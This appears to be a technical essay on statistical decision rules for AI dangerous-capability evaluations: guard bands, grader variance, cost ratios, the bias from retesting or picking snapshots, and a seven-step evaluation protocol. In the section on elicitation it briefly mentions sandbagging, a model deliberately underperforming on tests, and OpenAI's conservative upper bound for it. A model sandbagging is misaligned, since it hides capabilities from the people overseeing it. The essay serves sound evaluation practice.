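| Rule | Chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Clear if the score is below the threshold | 50% | Neither side |
| Clear only if the upper bound is below | 5% | The developer, who must show that the model is below |
| Clear unless the lower bound is above | 95% | Whoever wants restrictions, who must show that the model is above |
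| Three zones: clear if the upper bound is below, flag if the lower bound is above, otherwise undecided | 5% cleared, 5% flagged, 90% undecided | Depends on what happens to undecided models |

JCGM 106 calls the chance of wrongly accepting an item the "consumer's risk" and the chance of wrongly rejecting one the "producer's risk". For a dangerous capability, the consumer's risk falls mostly on the public, including people who never use the model.

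The choice of rule also affects whether developers benefit from measuring well. A developer who wants to release a model benefits from paying for more graders if uncertainty counts against clearing it. If the model is instead cleared unless the lower bound is above the threshold, the developer benefits from a small, noisy test, because a wide interval is less likely to lie entirely above the threshold.

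A three-zone rule needs a default for models that fall in the middle zone. OpenAI's treatment of Astra amounted to such a rule, with caution as the default. If models in the middle zone were instead released with ordinary safeguards, the zone would do little more than delay their release. Anthropic's long-form virology cut-offs of 0.50 and 0.80 also make three zones, but Anthropic compares them with the score itself. The zones allow for doubt about what a score of 0.65 means, but not about whether a score of 0.79 is really below 0.80.

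### A score of 74% against a threshold of 80%

In the pilot with 270 marks, the standard deviation of leniency across graders was four percentage points. Suppose the full evaluation has 100 items with ten runs each, and the checkpoint scores 74%. The decision depends on which errors the evaluator includes:

| What the standard error covers | Standard error (points) | 95% upper bound | Below 80%? |
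|---|---|---|---|
| These items, run noise only | 0.9 | 75.5% | Yes |
| These items, one grader | 4.2 | 80.9% | No |
| These items, four graders | 2.2 | 77.7% | Yes |
| Items like these, four graders | 3.9 | 80.4% | No |

An evaluator who used one grader and calculated the standard error from the spread between runs would report an upper bound of 75.5% and clear the model comfortably. That bound doesn't account for the chance that the grader is harsh and made a dangerous model look safe.

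The four-grader figures assume that the average stays at 74%, which the evaluator can't know before adding the graders. If the other three gave an average of 78%, the overall score would be 77%, with an upper bound of 80.7% for these items. Adding the graders would then have been useful because it showed that the first one was harsh.

Whether to use the 77.7% or the 80.4% depends on what the threshold is meant to describe. If 80% is meant to describe ability at this kind of work, the wider target applies and the result is undecided. The narrower target is defensible when the threshold is about this particular test, for example when human experts answered the same 100 items and their average set the threshold.

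Having only a few graders makes the bound even less certain. If the evaluator estimates the grader spread from the four graders' marks, the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution. For four graders it is 2.35 instead of 1.645, which raises the bound for these items from 77.7% to 79.2%. The higher figure is slightly too cautious, because the run-to-run part of the error is estimated much more precisely. The wider bound rises only to about 80.6%, because most of its error comes from items and there are a hundred of them.

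With one grader, the evaluator has to take the spread from the pilot, which had three graders. The multiplier is then 2.92 and the upper bound is 86.3%. Clearing the model would require a score below about 68%.

### Setting the guard band from costs

The 95% level is a convention. The right level depends on how bad it is to clear a dangerous model (a false clearance) compared with holding back or restricting a harmless one (a false alarm).

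Let p be the probability, after seeing the score, that the true score is at or above the threshold. Clearing the model has an expected cost of p times the cost of a false clearance. Not clearing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If a false clearance is r times as costly, clearing the model is the cheaper choice when:

p < 1 / (1 + r)

If the errors are normally distributed and all true scores seemed equally plausible before the test, this fixes the guard band:

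| Cost of a false clearance relative to a false alarm (r) | Highest acceptable p | Guard band in standard errors | One grader (points) | Four graders (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.64 | 6.9 | 3.7 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.33 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 3.09 | 13.0 | 6.9 |

The last two columns are for the fixed set of 100 items. An evaluator who uses the usual 95% bound treats a false clearance as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. With one grader, clearing the model at an average score of 74% makes sense only if a false clearance is less than about 12 times as bad. With four graders and the same average, the limit rises to about 280 times.

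Nobody knows the ratio precisely. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data. But a rough ratio can be enough, because treating a false clearance as ten times worse, which raises the ratio from 99 to 999, widens the guard band by only a third.

That holds if the evaluator knows the standard error. If the evaluator estimates the grader spread from only four graders, the t distribution gives guard bands of about 10 points for a ratio of 99 and 23 points for a ratio of 999. A developer who thinks a mistake would be catastrophic can't get the confidence they need from four graders, whatever the average.

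Earlier results should affect the decision too. Suppose the previous checkpoint's results suggest that the new one's true score is around 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If one grader then gives it 74%, chance probably lowered that score somewhat. Combining the score with the earlier expectation moves the best estimate to 78.6% and raises the probability of being above the threshold from 8% to 33%. Evaluators should record their expectations before testing, because it is easy to find a reason afterwards for expecting whatever happened.

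The formula treats all false clearances as equally bad, although with a threshold of 80%, clearing a model whose true score is 95% is presumably worse than clearing one whose true score is 81%. A fuller calculation would weight the harm at each possible true score by that score's probability. Little is known about how harm rises with the score, so this would mostly add more guesses.

### Testing again until the model passes

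A guard band does little good if the developer can choose which result to use. Suppose the true score is 83%, the threshold is 80%, and the standard error is 5 points. With a direct comparison, one test wrongly clears the model 27% of the time. If the developer runs three independent tests and keeps the lowest score, the chance rises to 62%:

1 − (1 − 0.274)³ = 0.62

With five tests it is 80%. Averaging the three tests instead would reduce it to 15%. How the developer uses the same data can therefore make the decision much better or much worse.

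A team can select for low scores even when it acts in good faith. A team that sees a surprisingly high score will look for a fault in the set-up, often find one, fix it and test again. It will scrutinize a surprisingly low score less. Checking only the high scores has an effect similar to keeping the lowest result, even when every fault the team found was real.

Requiring the upper bound to be below the threshold makes wrongly clearing this model less likely. A single test would then wrongly clear it 1.2% of the time. Using the lowest of three would do so 3.7% of the time, so the risk would still be about three times as high as the developer thinks.

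The size of the effect depends on what varies between tests. If most of the error comes from one grader's leniency and the same grader marks every retest, the scores will hardly change, so there is little to select from. Switching graders between tests makes selection far more effective. If leniency varies between graders with a standard deviation of four points, the harshest of four graders will on average score a model about four points lower than a typical grader would. Choosing the panel after seeing the pilot marks can therefore bias the score even if the model is never retested.

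Having many tests creates the same problem. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold on ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of clearing it. If one clearing result is enough to rule out the capability, the model has about a 40% chance of being cleared. But if all ten tests must clear a model, a harmless one with an 85% chance on each is cleared only about 20% of the time.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from training, and many of its dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Some of the differences between snapshots are real, because each has different weights. But if three snapshots had the same true score of 77%, with a standard error of 5 points, the highest measured score would reach 80% about 62% of the time, compared with 27% for a single snapshot. This upward bias is sensible if the aim is to avoid clearing a dangerous model,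 but it makes a high score weaker evidence of danger than it looks. These scores also aren't comparable with those of a model tested once.

Retesting is legitimate when the developer plans it and uses all the results. For example, the plan could allow one extension if the first result is inconclusive, and base the final score on both stages. Using a 97.5% bound at each stage, with a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 1.645, keeps the total chance of clearing a model at the threshold to 5% or less.

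### Is measurement error the main problem?

Critics could object that elicitation errors may be much larger than four points. Anthropic's choice of software more than doubled Opus 4.6's best speed-up in one test, and OpenAI treats the result of any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. A confidence bound doesn't account for these errors or for the error from asking the wrong questions.

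This is a good reason not to treat the upper bound as a limit on the model's real ability. The evaluator should add a separate allowance for elicitation. If better tools could plausibly raise the score by five points, the four-grader bound for these items goes from 77.7% to 82.7%. The allowance is added to the whole bound because weak elicitation pushes scores down, whereas random errors can partly cancel. OpenAI's framework suggests something similar for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. If its testers can't overcome it, they can use a "conservative upper bound" of the model's results when it wasn't holding back.

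Measuring the noise also helps with elicitation. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new set of tools adds five points to a model's score. If a different grader marks each version, the standard error of the difference is six points, and the evaluator could easily reject tools that work. If the same grader marks both, the standard error is only about two points.

Another objection is that many thresholds have no score. OpenAI's lower biological threshold depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, and no test percentage is equivalent to that. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds "can be challenging".

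A guard band can't settle a qualitative question, but developers still use scores, through indicative and alert thresholds, to choose which models to investigate further. A guard band is easy to justify at this stage because a false alarm leads only to an extra investigation. Qualitative evidence also has measurement error. Expert ratings and staff surveys depend on who took part, and a developer can check how much the conclusion would change with different participants.

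Anthropic also considers the exact point of crossing a threshold "less consequential" when the safeguards for it are already in place. The cost formula supports this. If a developer has already built the safeguards and they inconvenience few users, a false alarm does little harm, so r is very large and it makes sense to assume that the model has crossed the threshold.

Precise measurement matters most when safeguards don't exist yet. If a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm could stop a major project, and a false clearance could be disastrous, so better measurement is worth a lot of money.

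The most practical objection to wide margins is that they delay the release of harmless models that people would have used for medicine or cyberdefence. Under the 95% rule with one grader, a model whose true score is 74% would be cleared against a threshold of 80% only 41% of the time. The delay is a serious drawback, but it comes mostly from poor measurement. With four graders, the same rule would clear the model 85% of the time, with no increase in the risk of clearing a model whose true score is at the threshold. If a model isn't cleared, the developer can still release it with restricted access or added safeguards while collecting more data.

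In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases but argues that they allow it to proceed with greater confidence. This suggests that at least one large developer does not consider delay alone a decisive objection. It is weak evidence about guard bands in particular, because the requirements go well beyond capability scores.

### A protocol

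The following procedure uses the pilot's numbers, but the steps don't depend on them.

1. **Define the decision.** Write down the threshold, whether the score should describe these items or items like them, the cost ratio, and what happens to an undecided model. Specify how to summarise repeated runs, because a threshold for average success is no use for a score based on at least one success in several attempts.

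2. **Run a pilot.** Thirty items with three runs each are enough to estimate the item and run components roughly. Use as many graders as possible, have all of them mark every answer, and have them regrade some. Check that no cache is returning old responses.

3. **Plan the main evaluation from the components.** In the example, items contribute two-thirds of the error variance for the wider target, even with 100 of them. Using 200 items with five runs each, instead of 100 with ten, requires the same number of answers and marks. At a score of 74% it would lower the upper bound from 80.4% to 79.2%, or about 79.5% after allowing for there being only four graders. The extra cost is writing another hundred questions.

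4. **Fix the choices that could change the result.** Name the checkpoint or the rule for choosing it, the graders, the rubric, the elicitation set-up, and the treatment of refusals, cheating and interrupted runs. Set the number of runs and the stopping rule. If someone finds a fault during testing, they should fix it for every run and keep the original results on file. Ideally, the person who decides whether something counts as a fault doesn't know whether the score was high or low.

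5. **Test, and apply the rule once.** If the plan allows a second stage, use the 97.5% bound at both stages and combine all the data at the end. The second look has a price. With 200 items, five runs and four graders, a score of 74% has a 97.5% upper bound of 80.2%, so a result that would have cleared the model in a one-stage plan is now undecided.

6. **Report the components.** Publish the score with the standard error for each target, the variance components, the numbers of items, runs and graders, each grader's average, and every test of the checkpoint, including abandoned ones. State any allowance for elicitation separately, so that readers can substitute their own.

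7. **If the result is undecided, reduce the largest component.** After the move to 200 items, items still account for about half the error variance and graders for about two-fifths. Doubling the graders to eight would bring the 97.5% bound down to about 79.5%, if the average stayed at 74%. Doubling the runs would leave it at about 80%, because run noise is only 7% of the variance. If the developer can't afford more items or graders and the last planned stage is over, the model stays undecided and the default from step 1 applies.
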